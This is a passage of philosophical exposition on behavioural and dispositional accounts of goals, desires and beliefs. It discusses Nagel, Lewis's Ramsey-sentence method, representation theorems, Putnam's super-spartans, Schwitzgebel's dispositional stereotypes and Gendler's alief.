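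The definitions do not mention beliefs, desires, purposes, designers or history. An observer can apply them by putting a system in different situations and watching where it ends up, without looking inside it. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might turn out to pursue victims its designer never meant it to harm. On this approach, killing those people would be the weapon's goal. A system that came together by accident could also have a goal, which is hard to allow on the theories of Millikan and Papineau.

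Nagel's version concerns what happens when one part of a system changes. Suppose a room has a thermostat set to 20°C and a heater that can supply 2 kilowatts. At 20°C the room loses 1 kilowatt, so the heater runs half the time. Someone then opens a window, and the loss at that temperature rises to 1.5 kilowatts. If nothing else changed, the room would get colder. But the thermostat responds to the drop, the heater runs three-quarters of the time, and the room returns to 20°C. Nagel called a change like opening the window a "primary variation", and he called a system "directively organized" towards a state if its other parts change in ways that keep or restore that state.

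The heating can compensate for only a limited loss of heat. If someone opens every window and the loss rises to 3 kilowatts, the heater will run all the time and the room will still get colder. Nagel therefore treated directive organisation as a matter of degree, with a system being more directively organised the wider the range of changes it can compensate for.

Applied to three systems, the tests give these results:

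| System | Outcome | Starting points | Disturbances it makes up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | hitting the target | many launch sites | the target turns; the wind changes |
| Room with thermostat | 20°C | any cooler temperature the heater can cope with | someone opens a window |
| Ball in a bowl | resting at the bottom | anywhere on the side of the bowl | someone gives it a push |

The ball passes both tests, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau similarly contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is plainly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which plainly isn't.

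Nagel excluded the ball by requiring the parts of a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that the state of one does not by itself fix the state of another at the same moment. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms control the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, its arms can turn at any speed, however fast the engine is going. The forces that displace the ball and the forces that return it cannot be separated in this way, because the laws of motion fix both. Other writers require negative feedback, which the ball also lacks.

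Tugby, in *Teleology*, wonders whether the extra conditions are necessary. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so we could say that the ball has a little of it. The ball returns to the bottom after a push, but not after someone lifts it out and puts it on the table. A missile can correct for a much wider range of disturbances. This answer has the advantage of defining goals purely by behaviour, whereas Nagel's condition and the feedback condition both require some knowledge of how the system works inside. The feedback condition may also exclude too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement, yet the snake is surely trying to catch the frog.

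*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) still takes this approach. It keeps Nagel's two features and holds that polarised light can direct a beetle even if neither the beetle nor anything else has thoughts about where the beetle is going.

### Missing goals and multiple goals

As defined above, a plastic system reaches its outcome, but many things fail to reach their goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots. It then turns back too sharply and overshoots further on the other side, swinging more and more widely until it misses altogether. The machine still seems to have been heading for the light.

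Israel Scheffler developed this objection in 1963. In one of his examples, a dog in a cave paws at a door that nobody opens. The dog appears to be trying to get out, but it never does. In other cases, the thing sought does not exist. If chemists spend years searching for a nonexistent element, no route leads to it from any starting point, and they can get no feedback from it.

Braithwaite could have dropped the requirement that the behaviour succeed, but Scheffler argued that this leads to a second difficulty. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out, its behaviour alone is consistent with waiting for a mouse or waiting for a bird. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby might have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with. On most theories, this only limits what an observer can know. The problem is more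 serious if the goal *consists in* the pattern of behaviour, because when the pattern fits three outcomes equally well, there is no further fact about which of them was the goal.

The natural response is to include what the agent would have done. Andrew Woodfield, who did not hold such a theory himself, considered this response in 1976 on behalf of theorists like Braithwaite. Slightly simplified, the proposal was that behaviour is directed to an outcome if it would have ended in that outcome if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing. For example, the dog would have left the cave if the door had been open, and the chemists would have found their element if it had existed.

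The proposal depends on what counts as an obstacle, and we cannot list everything that might keep a dog in a cave. If we instead define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, then, as Tugby points out, the proposal becomes trivial, because any behaviour would have ended in any outcome if nothing had prevented it. Opening the door might also change what the dog wants, for instance by letting in freezing air.

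Scheffler had already seen that counterfactuals might not pick out a single goal. If a mouse had appeared, a cat crouching at a mousehole would have gone after it, but the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared. Both conditionals are true, yet the cat was not crouching there to get cream.

We can narrow down the cat's goal by asking what would make it give up. It would presumably leave if the mice moved out and their smell faded, but it would stay if someone poured away the cream in the kitchen. Its crouching therefore depends on the mice but not on the cream, and this too is a fact about what the cat would do. Other tests could narrow the goal further. For example, a clockwork toy might show whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for anything small that moves. But such tests might not always leave exactly one candidate.

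Some theorists have therefore looked for the goal inside the system. In 1979 Frederick Adams proposed that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. He prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real property of the system, and this property makes the counterfactuals about its behavior true. On his view, what the cat would do is evidence of its goal but does not constitute it.

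### Milk, but not spoiled milk

A person, unlike the cat, can say what she wants, but Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue in *Getting what you want* that even a sincere and accurate report may describe the goal too broadly. For example, Millie says, "I want to drink some milk, but the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled," and she doesn't drink it.

Most philosophers assume that if someone wants *p*, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the possible worlds where *p* is true. Millie would then have a desire that any drink of milk would satisfy. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue against this from her dispositions:

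1. If Millie had a desire that was satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk, she would be disposed to do what she believes will result in her drinking milk.
2. She believes that the only milk available is spoiled, and she is not disposed to drink it.
3. So she has no desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk.
4. But she does want to drink milk.

It follows that the common assumption is false. Millie's desire is satisfied only by certain ways of drinking milk.

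Someone might deny the fourth step and say that Millie really wants *fresh* milk and was speaking loosely, but she would not have to take back her claim that she wants milk if challenged. A woman who lives just outside Paris may tell strangers at a party in London that she lives in Paris, but she would have to take it back if challenged. Millie can say both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk, just as a man who lives in the Marais can say both that he lives there and that he lives in Paris.

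The second step is more open to dispute. Perhaps Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, and her wish not to be sick outweighs the disposition. Similarly, Portia wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. However, Portia sees something attractive in the car, while the sour, lumpy milk has none of the qualities Millie likes in milk.

Grant and Phillips-Brown add a case with no competing desire. Trina wants someone to plant a tree in her garden by tonight, to hide her neighbour's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get today are bonsais. She has nothing against bonsais and wouldn't mind either way if a friend offered to plant one, but she does nothing to get one. Since no other desire is stopping her, the best explanation is that she was never disposed to have a bonsai planted.

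The first step relies on the principle that people are disposed to bring about exactly the set of worlds that would satisfy their desires. A larger or smaller set gives the wrong predictions. Suppose Millie wants to drink fresh milk. The worlds where she either drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle include every world that satisfies her desire, but she is not disposed to bring about whichever of the two is easier. Some of the worlds that satisfy her desire are ones where she drinks fresh milk and poisons her mother, and she is not disposed to do that either.

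If the argument works, Smith's and Stalnaker's definitions both need changing, because under both, a person who wants *p* is disposed to bring about *p* by whatever means she believes will work. Grant and Phillips-Brown do not claim that desires are dispositions. A dispositionalist can accept their conclusion by saying that the disposition determines what the desire is for, and that "I want some milk" is a true but incomplete description of the desire. To complete the description, an observer would have to find out what Millie would do if someone offered her warm milk, goat's milk, or milk that was a day past its date.

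## The objection that the definitions are circular

Whether Mina takes her umbrella depends on both what she believes and what she wants, so Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire and desire partly in terms of belief. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had already argued in the 1950s that any definition of a belief or desire by behaviour is either false or circular. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block says this is probably the most influential argument against behaviourism, the view that facts about minds are just facts about how people behave and would behave.

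### The Chisholm–Geach objection

Applied to the belief that it is raining, the objection runs as follows:

1. To define the belief by behaviour, we must say what someone who has it would do in certain circumstances, without using any mental terms.
2. What the belief leads a person to do depends on what she wants and what else she believes.
3. So any conditional that mentions only her circumstances and her behaviour will be false of some people who have the belief.
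4. To correct the conditional, we must add to its if-clause that she has certain desires and certain other beliefs.
5. The definition then contains the very terms we wanted to define.

For example, "if she goes out, she will take an umbrella" is false of a woman who believes it is raining but likes getting wet. "If she goes out and wants to stay dry, she will take an umbrella" is false of a woman who also believes it is raining but thinks her umbrella leaks. We can add the condition that she believes the umbrella will keep her dry, but then the definition of believing contains the word "believes".

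Defining wanting first doesn't remove the circularity. Block considers the proposal that a man wants an ice cream cone if he is disposed to grasp one when it is presented to him. But a man who wants one may not grasp it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if he believes he would then owe a favour and cares more about avoiding that. So the definition of wanting has to mention what the man believes. If we use it to replace "wants" in the definition of belief, "believes" reappears, and repeating the substitution never removes both terms.

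Defining belief as a disposition to assent has the same problem. The test already requires that the person want to reveal her opinion, and Stich adds in *The Theory-Theory* that she must believe that saying yes would reveal it.

A dispositionalist can reject the objection's first step, which assumes that the aim is to reduce belief to outward behaviour. Liberal dispositionalists have no such aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so they can let a definition of belief mention desires and still learn something from it. But such a definition does not explain what makes a physical thing a believer, which Stalnaker wanted to explain. Stanley quotes Barry Loewer's test for theories like Stalnaker's. Such a theory must attribute the beliefs that people ordinarily would and specify everything it relies on without mentioning other beliefs or meanings.

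### Defining belief and desire together

Physicists would have a similar difficulty if they tried to define mass by a single test. In Stich's example, two objects have equal mass if they balance on a pair of scales. The test fails if one object is iron, the other is wood, and a strong magnet is nearby. We could require that the same forces act on both objects, but we would need the concept of mass to explain "same forces". In response, philosophers of science stopped trying to define such terms one at a time and suggested that a term like "mass" gets its meaning from its place in a whole theory.

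Lewis applied this idea to the mind, using a technique that goes back to Ramsey. In his example, a detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X had once been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests haven't been told who X, Y and Z are, but they understand that the names stand for whichever three people did these things. X is partly "the one who gave Z the pipe" and Z is partly "the one who got the pipe from X", but this causes no trouble because the story introduces both names together.

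Lewis proposed that common-sense psychology introduces mental terms in the same way. Here is a toy version with one belief and one desire:

- Rain in front of a person's open eyes typically causes her to believe that it is raining.
- A soaking typically causes a person to want to stay dry.
- When a person goes out, believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry together typically cause her to put up an umbrella, and neither does so without the other.

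The first thing to do is to join these into one long sentence. We then replace "believing that it is raining" with *x* and "wanting to stay dry" with *y* throughout, and say that something fits:

There are states *x* and *y* such that rain in front of a person's open eyes typically causes *x*, a soaking typically causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together, but neither alone, typically cause the person to put up an umbrella when going outside.

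Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It contains no mental terms, and if exactly one pair of states fits it, we can use it to define both attitudes:

- A person believes that it is raining if and only if she is in the state that fits the *x* place.
- A person wants to stay dry if and only if she is in the state that fits the *y* place.

The definition of belief still depends on a second state, but it isn't circular, because it identifies that state by its causes and effects without using the term "desire".

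In the third clause of the toy theory, *x* and *y* play exactly the same part, so that clause alone would not make *x* the belief and *y* the desire. The first two clauses distinguish them by their causes. A fuller theory could also use their other effects, since the belief would lead someone who wanted to get wet to leave her umbrella behind.

Lewis's method lets a dispositionalist define belief and desire without mental terms, and it doesn't specify what the two states are made of, so Rudolfo the alien could have both. But it gives up a separate behavioural definition for each attitude, because putting up an umbrella is the effect of a belief and a desire together. It also means that either all the mental terms it defines refer to something or none do. Lewis accepted that if common-sense psychology were mostly false, nobody would have any beliefs or desires. Since *x* and *y* are states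 that cause behaviour, Ryle could not have accepted these definitions as they stand.

Stich doubts that the method works as well for beliefs as for pain. A pinprick to the finger typically causes a pricking pain, which typically makes the person pull the finger away. But nothing in particular typically causes the belief that Mozart was a Freemason. Stich's own belief that Ouagadougou was the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) hardly led him to do anything. We might define such beliefs by the inferences people draw from them, but there are infinitely many such inferences. Nobody has ever believed that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, so that belief has no typical causes or effects.

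Lewis had a way to avoid much of this problem. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* explains that Lewis often preferred to treat a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as a single state. The theory then needs only general principles about how someone with a given system would behave, not a clause about pickles. One of these, which Lewis (1974) called the Rationalization Principle in *Radical Interpretation*, is that a person's beliefs and desires should give her good reasons for what she does. More exactly, of the things she could do, she does the one with the highest expected value, given her degrees of belief and how much she values each outcome.

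### One set of choices, two sets of attitudes

Even with this principle, the method picks out someone's beliefs and desires only if one system fits her better than any other. Block notes that the Chisholm–Geach objection leads to a further problem. If behaviour depends on a combination of mental states, different combinations might produce the same behaviour. Perfect actors are the usual example, but the problem can arise without pretence.

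Mina thinks there is one chance in three that it will rain. Her friend Tess thinks there are two chances in three. Tess also minds everything that happens in the rain half as much as Mina does, and everything that happens in dry weather twice as much. The middle columns show how much of a nuisance each outcome would be:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina takes an umbrella | 2 | 2 | 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 2 = 2 |
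| Mina leaves it | 12 | 0 | 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 0 = 4 |
| Tess takes an umbrella | 1 | 4 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 |
| Tess leaves it | 6 | 0 | 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4 |

Both women take an umbrella, and they would agree about any other choice between actions that don't affect the weather. This is because each outcome contributes to an action's expected value only through its probability multiplied by its value. Tess's probability for rain is twice Mina's, but her values for the outcomes in rain are half as large, so the products are equal. In general, if we change someone's probability for each state from *p* to *q*, where neither is zero, and multiply the value of every outcome in that state by *p*/*q*, all her actions keep the same expected value.

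Bets don't distinguish Mina from Tess either. If Mina values a pound equally whatever the weather, then Tess values it half as much in the rain and twice as much when it is dry, and both will stake £1 on rain if they stand to win more than £2. Ramsey's formula gives both of them a degree of belief in rain of 1/3, which is wrong about Tess. A forecast would not distinguish them if they both took it equally seriously, because they would still make the same choices after hearing it.

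A machine that controlled the weather would reveal the difference between Mina and Tess. If each were already holding an umbrella, Mina would not care whether the machine made it rain, but Tess would switch it on. Someone who defines belief by what people would do in every possible situation can appeal to cases like this, but they do not solve the problem in general. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people have preferences about how the world is as well as about what they do, so they can prefer rain to dry weather. According to *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021), even a complete set of these preferences usually fixes only the products of probability and value, just as the area of a rectangle does not fix the lengths of its sides. In the paper's example, Karla may think "it will snow in Copenhagen and I will have a successful career"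 is more likely than "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career", yet all her preferences could also fit the opposite ranking.

Some mathematical results seem to show that this can't happen. According to a *representation theorem*, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities, together with one scale of values, makes her choices maximise expected value. But the standard theorems assume that an outcome is worth the same whatever else is true, which rules out people like Tess. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that real people are arguably like her in this respect. The conditions on preferences can also be very demanding. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain that Leonard Savage's theorem requires a person to have preferences about acts that would have the same consequence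 in every possible state, including one in which a meteorite kills everyone.

Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that even someone who meets all the conditions can be interpreted in more than one way. The theorem finds the only probabilities that fit her choices, assuming she maximises expected value. But she might instead have degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, and combine them with her values by some other rule. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that turns a probability *p* below 1 into 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, so that 1/4 becomes −2/3, 1/2 becomes 0 and 3/4 becomes 2. A person with these degrees of belief would make the same choices as an expected-value maximiser with the original probabilities if her rule in effect converted them back before weighing the outcomes.

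Zynda concluded that the numbers do not describe anything real. Only what the rival interpretations have in common is real, such as that she thinks rain more likely than snow. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, because it would then make no sense to say that she thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that she is more confident of rain than her brother is. Yet such differences explain how people behave. You would decide almost at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. Zynda's proposal also does not help with Mina and Tess, who disagree about which weather is more likely.

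Meacham and Weisberg conclude that we cannot define degrees of belief in terms of preferences. They imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's preferences, and so his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in peril and knows how to do it, but he would still act to keep her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the representation theorem still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before.

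A dispositionalist is likely to say that the story is impossible, because wanting Adler to be safe just is being disposed to keep her safe. Meacham and Weisberg answer with a dilemma about the claim that people have whatever beliefs and desires would make their choices maximise expected value. If the claim is empirical, the evidence is against it. For example, many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. If the claim is a definition, it defines something other than what we ordinarily call belief and desire, and by that definition people whose preferences break the theorem's rules have no beliefs or desires.

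The dilemma is a good reason not to read exact degrees of belief off a person's preferences. It is a weaker objection to other forms of dispositionalism. Elliott stresses that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational, so an occasional trip across town would not stop them from having beliefs. And a liberal dispositionalist can say what has changed in Holmes, who would presumably now be pleased to hear that Adler was in danger. Similarly, Tess would be more surprised than Mina by a dry afternoon. But pleasure and surprise are also mental states, so anyone who wants a definition free of mental terms must add them to the theory and define them together with belief and desire.

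### Indication, charity and indeterminacy

Since choices fix only a combination of belief and desire, we could separate the two by settling one of them in some other way. Stalnaker's requirement that beliefs indicate their causes would settle the beliefs. Suppose Mina and Tess are looking at the same clouds, and it rains on one in three days that start like this. Stalnaker wrote about full belief, but if we extend his requirement to degrees, then under optimal conditions both women should believe to degree 1/3 that it will rain. We can then infer from their choices how much they mind each outcome, and we find that Tess has the same beliefs and desires as Mina.

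This account still uses counterfactuals, but they now include what would put a person into a state as well as what the state would lead her to do. The weak point is the phrase "under optimal conditions". People have many false beliefs, so the optimal conditions have to exclude whatever causes these errors. If the conditions include having no misleading beliefs, the definition is circular again and the theory fails Loewer's test. If the conditions are physical, such as good light and healthy eyes, a person can meet them and still make a mistake. Indication is most plausible for beliefs about what is in front of us. It is much harder to say which physical conditions would guarantee that people believed Mozart was a Freemason only if he was one.

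Principles of charity are rules for preferring interpretations on which a person makes sense. Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes and desires. Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, we should credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place, including the mistakes we would have made given his evidence. If Tess has had much the same life as Mina, the more charitable interpretation is that Tess gives rain one chance in three and feels the usual way about getting wet.

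What Tess says would also be evidence that she doesn't expect rain. Speaking is an action, so if she really makes the same choices as Mina in all these situations, and Mina tells people that it probably won't rain, Tess does too. To maintain that Tess expects rain, we would have to say that she is insincere or means something unusual by "probably". Lewis's further principle that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say counts against both suggestions.

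Donald Davidson's version of charity requires an interpreter to read a speaker so that as many as possible of the sentences she holds true are true. The interpreter must first identify those sentences, which Davidson hoped to do from the speaker's preferences, using Jeffrey's theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that this brings back the trade-off between belief and desire. Karla's preferences might fit both an interpretation on which she gives one sentence a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and an interpretation that reverses the figures. If holding a sentence true requires giving it a probability above 0.5, her preferences don't determine which of the two she holds true, so the interpreter has no fixed set of sentences to apply charity to.

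They have a different objection to Lewis, that we can't say what Karla ought to believe given her evidence until we know what that evidence is, which is already a fact about her mind. This objection is less convincing, because Lewis's joint definition can cover experiences as well. Elliott quotes Lewis's suggestion about how to identify a visual experience: if seeing round objects is what usually puts people into a certain state, that state may well be the experience of seeing something round. We can then look for the experiences, beliefs and desires that fit together best, without identifying any of them first.

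Charity may also make people seem more sensible than they are. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argued that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise, which he thought absurd. Lewis's principle is less open to this objection, because it lets someone with misleading evidence be wrong about a great deal. It has more trouble with unusual people, because the charitable interpretation of Tess is false if she really does care less about everything when it rains.

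Lewis's later work gives him an answer. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, by considering Karl on his own. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) sets out his revised view, on which what Karl believes and desires depends on the roles that his physical states typically play, and Karl may not be typical. So if Tess is in the state that typically plays the role of expecting rain, she expects rain, even if that state leads to different behaviour in her. Tess and Mina can then differ, but only because Tess's beliefs no longer depend solely on her own dispositions. Lewis also argued that many systems of belief and desire would fit all the facts about a person's choices and sensory evidence, so we have to rule some systems out as ineligible from the start. Elliott agrees, and thinks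 that the representation theorems give us no good reason to doubt it.

The last option is to say that when two interpretations fit equally well, there is no fact about which is right. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which record the same temperatures in different units. The comparison fits some cases, such as doubling every figure in Mina's half of the table, which only changes the units. But no change of units turns Mina's beliefs into Tess's, because one of them thinks rain is more likely than not and the other thinks the opposite.

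Lewis accepted indeterminacy when every interpretation fits imperfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but he refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He called this a credo and offered no proof of it. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

Accepting indeterminacy weakens a dispositional account more when the remaining interpretations differ more. If they all put Mina's degree of belief in rain between 0.3 and 0.35, the account loses very little, since few people would expect Mina to have an exact figure in mind. But if Mina expects rain on some interpretations and not on others, the account doesn't determine what she believes.

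## Beliefs and goals that behaviour hides or only partly shows

Mina's beliefs affect her choices, even if those choices may not settle what she believes. Some beliefs seem to make no difference to what a person does. In Moscow in 1937, a careless remark about Stalin could get someone shot. A Muscovite who thought Stalin was a murderer might have applauded at meetings, hung Stalin's portrait on his wall and told no one, not even his wife, what he thought. If believing something is just being disposed to act as though it were true, it isn't obvious what his belief consisted in.

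A dispositionalist can answer that he would have talked if he had been safe in Paris. Keeping quiet is also a way of acting as though the belief were true, since someone who lives under a murderer and wants to stay alive would keep quiet. Other cases are harder because the agent lacks even these dispositions.

### Super-spartans, Weather Watchers and a monk

The best-known case is the community of "super-spartans" that Putnam (1965) imagined in *Brains and Behavior*. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but for ideological reasons they suppress every involuntary sign of it, including wincing, screaming and sweating. If they mention their pain, they do so in a pleasant voice.

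A behaviourist might reply that their children would still cry, which connects pain with behaviour in the species as a whole. Putnam therefore supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born sharing the adults' views. Suppose someone then talks one adult out of the ideology. He starts to groan when hurt, but says his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to make the absurd claim that this one adult's conversion had made it proper to attribute pain to the whole species.

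Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but suppress even talk of it, and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he doesn't scream. Putnam concluded that the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even what they will normally or probably do.

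Some behaviourists would object that the story is empty because nobody could tell these people from people who feel no pain. Putnam replied that we might be able to tell by examining their brains. Suppose scientists detect a new kind of wave coming from human brains, and find a simple code that turns it into English sentences matching what the person is thinking. If the same code turns the super-super-spartans' waves into complaints about pain, the best explanation is that they are in pain. Later evidence could overturn this conclusion, for example if a second kind of wave showed them gloating about having fooled the scientists with the first.

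The story needs more detail before it applies to belief. We can easily imagine pain behind a calm face, but a belief can last for years without any feeling, so we would have to say what is going on inside the person instead. The concealment would also have to be complete. Suppose people believe that the ice on a lake is thin and never show it. Staying off the ice would be acting on the belief, so they must be willing to walk across it and risk drowning. They must care more about hiding their opinion than about staying alive, in every situation they could meet. A community might hide one belief this way, but it is much harder to see how it could hide all its beliefs, because people who hide something act on beliefs about what would give them away.

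Paralysis can hide a belief even when the believer has no motive to hide it. A patient whose anaesthetic has failed, but whose muscles are still paralysed, may believe that the surgeon has started too early and be unable to blink. She would protest if the drug wore off. In 1994 Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally incapable of acting on them. If they are possible, a creature can want rain without being disposed to do anything about it. It would have a desire but no goal, because it has no behaviour that could be organised to bring rain about.

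Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) described a monk who is indifferent among all things. He gazes across a valley and believes that Mount Everest is on the other side, but there is no bet he would rather take than refuse. Ramsey's method cannot measure his beliefs because it infers them from preferences. The monk might be almost certain about the mountain and only fairly confident that it won't snow, but he has no preferences that could reveal the difference.

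### Some difference, or a capacity

Hocutt replied to Putnam in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* that few behaviourists thought everyone in a given state of mind must behave in the same obvious way. They typically claimed only that a change in someone's state of mind changes how she is disposed to behave in some way that others could detect. Super-spartans don't have to moan, as long as they behave differently when they are in pain.

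The original super-spartans meet this condition because they will sometimes admit to being in pain. The Muscovite meets it because of what he would have said in Paris. The super-super-spartans meet it only if their self-control has some detectable side effect, such as slowing their arithmetic while they are hurt, and we can stipulate that it has none. The Weather Watchers do not meet it. Hocutt's claim is also too weak to serve as a definition. If we know only that believing the ice is thin makes *some* difference to what people would do, we cannot tell who believes it.

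A proposal of Block's keeps the connection with particular kinds of behaviour, but adds conditions inside the agent. He distinguishes a disposition from a capacity roughly as follows:

- Disposition: if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*.
- Capacity: if the system is in inner state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*.

The paralysed patient is not disposed to answer questions, but she has the capacity to, because she would answer if her muscles were working. A super-super-spartan has the capacity to groan, because he would groan if he stopped wanting to hide his pain. Block points out that a behaviourist could describe the inner states in physiological terms, so the if-clauses need not mention wants or beliefs.

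Block offered this as an account of intelligence, where it works better than it would for belief. An intelligent person who plays the fool can still respond sensibly, and it seems that nobody could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. But a man who thinks the ice is thick can also act as though it were thin, and would do so if he wanted to trick a friend or if he changed his mind about the ice. To avoid counting him as believing that the ice is thin, we must say which of his inner states can vary and which must stay fixed. The one that must stay fixed is his belief about the ice, which is what we were trying to define. Block went on to reject the account even for intelligence, because he thought it also matters how a system produces its responses.

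### Dispositions to think and feel

Liberal dispositionalists do not accept that only behaviour counts. Ryle had already written that someone who believes the ice is thin is prone to shudder and to imagine disasters, as well as to skate warily. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops this into a full theory. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, which involves dispositions of three kinds:

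| Kind | A person who believes there is beer in her fridge |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | says so in suitable circumstances; looks in the fridge if she wants a beer |
| Phenomenal (conscious experience) | says so silently to herself; feels surprise if she opens the fridge and finds none |
| Cognitive | concludes that there is beer in the house |

The list goes on indefinitely. Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster a dispositional stereotype. A stereotype in his sense is a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with something, as they associate stripes and four legs with tigers. A three-legged tiger is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. His definition of belief, slightly reworded, is:

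A person believes that *p* if and only if she matches the dispositional stereotype for believing that *p* closely enough and in the right respects.

A person with every disposition in the stereotype has the belief, and a person with none of them lacks it. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions she has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even the disposition to feel that a sentence is true isn't enough, since people sometimes feel this about sentences they don't understand.

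Schwitzgebel models belief on personality traits. A hot-tempered man gets angry at minor provocations, cools down slowly after a fight and is quickly frustrated when he doesn't get his way. Schwitzgebel thinks being hot-tempered is nothing more than matching this pattern, and that believing something is much the same.

The dispositions in a stereotype hold only *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal). Joe can believe there is beer in his fridge even if he is too stingy to offer his guest any and denies having it. He can also believe it and stay silent because speaking would set off a bomb. Ordinary generalisations have exceptions too. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows at about five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or there is a freak snowstorm. But if Joe says he has no beer, and he isn't lying, under threat or confused about the question, we should conclude that he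 doesn't realise it is there.

Schwitzgebel thinks that people have to judge by experience whether a failure is excused or is a real counterexample, as scientists do with exceptions to their own generalisations. He considers the rule that a failure is excused if it is contained, as Joe's seems to be, since Joe still thinks about his beer and will talk about it again once the bomb is gone. He doubts that this rule adds much to the claim that an exception is harmless when the generalisation still holds elsewhere. Some of these excuses resemble masks, which stop a disposition from showing without removing it.

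This theory easily handles the silent believers. Contrary desires excuse the super-spartans' behaviour, and incapacity excuses the Weather Watchers'. Schwitzgebel adds that both still have the relevant dispositions to think and feel, and that otherwise we would have no reason to regard them as believers. The monk would presumably be surprised if the clouds parted and there was no mountain. Like other liberal theories, this one also escapes the Chisholm–Geach objection. However, other people cannot observe many of the dispositions that matter on this theory. The Muscovite's neighbours had no access to his private thoughts, so the theory clarifies the question of what he believed but does not make it easier for them to answer.

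### Saying one thing and doing another

People can also match the stereotype for a belief only in part. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet in a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something insightful than when other students do, and this bias affects her grading. If she is hiring an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is clever than she does for other applicants.

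Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. This is different from being only 60 per cent sure, because she is quite confident when she argues for equality, and her reactions in class contradict it just as firmly. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Once we have said exactly when it is likely to crash, there is no further question of whether it is *really* stable.

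Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think instead that people like Juliet believe what they sincerely judge to be true. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) attributes the remaining reactions to a different state, which she calls *alief*. Her first example is a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. Visitors who walk out on it must believe it will hold them, or they would not go. But some are terrified, because they also *alieve* something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

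An alief typically links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move, and something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets them off together. In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people ate a piece of fudge and were then reluctant to eat more of it shaped like dog faeces, although they knew the ingredients were identical. Gendler argues that such people are not uncertain or forgetful. She once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While explaining that she didn't have the wallet, she began searching her bag for it to put the cash in.

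If aliefs exist, a dispositionalist about belief has fewer dispositions to account for. The visitor's trembling belongs to her alief, so it doesn't count against her belief that the glass is safe. On this view, Juliet believes the races are equal but has racist aliefs. According to Schwitzgebel, Gendler separates the two states mainly because beliefs change in response to evidence, whereas aliefs change through habit.

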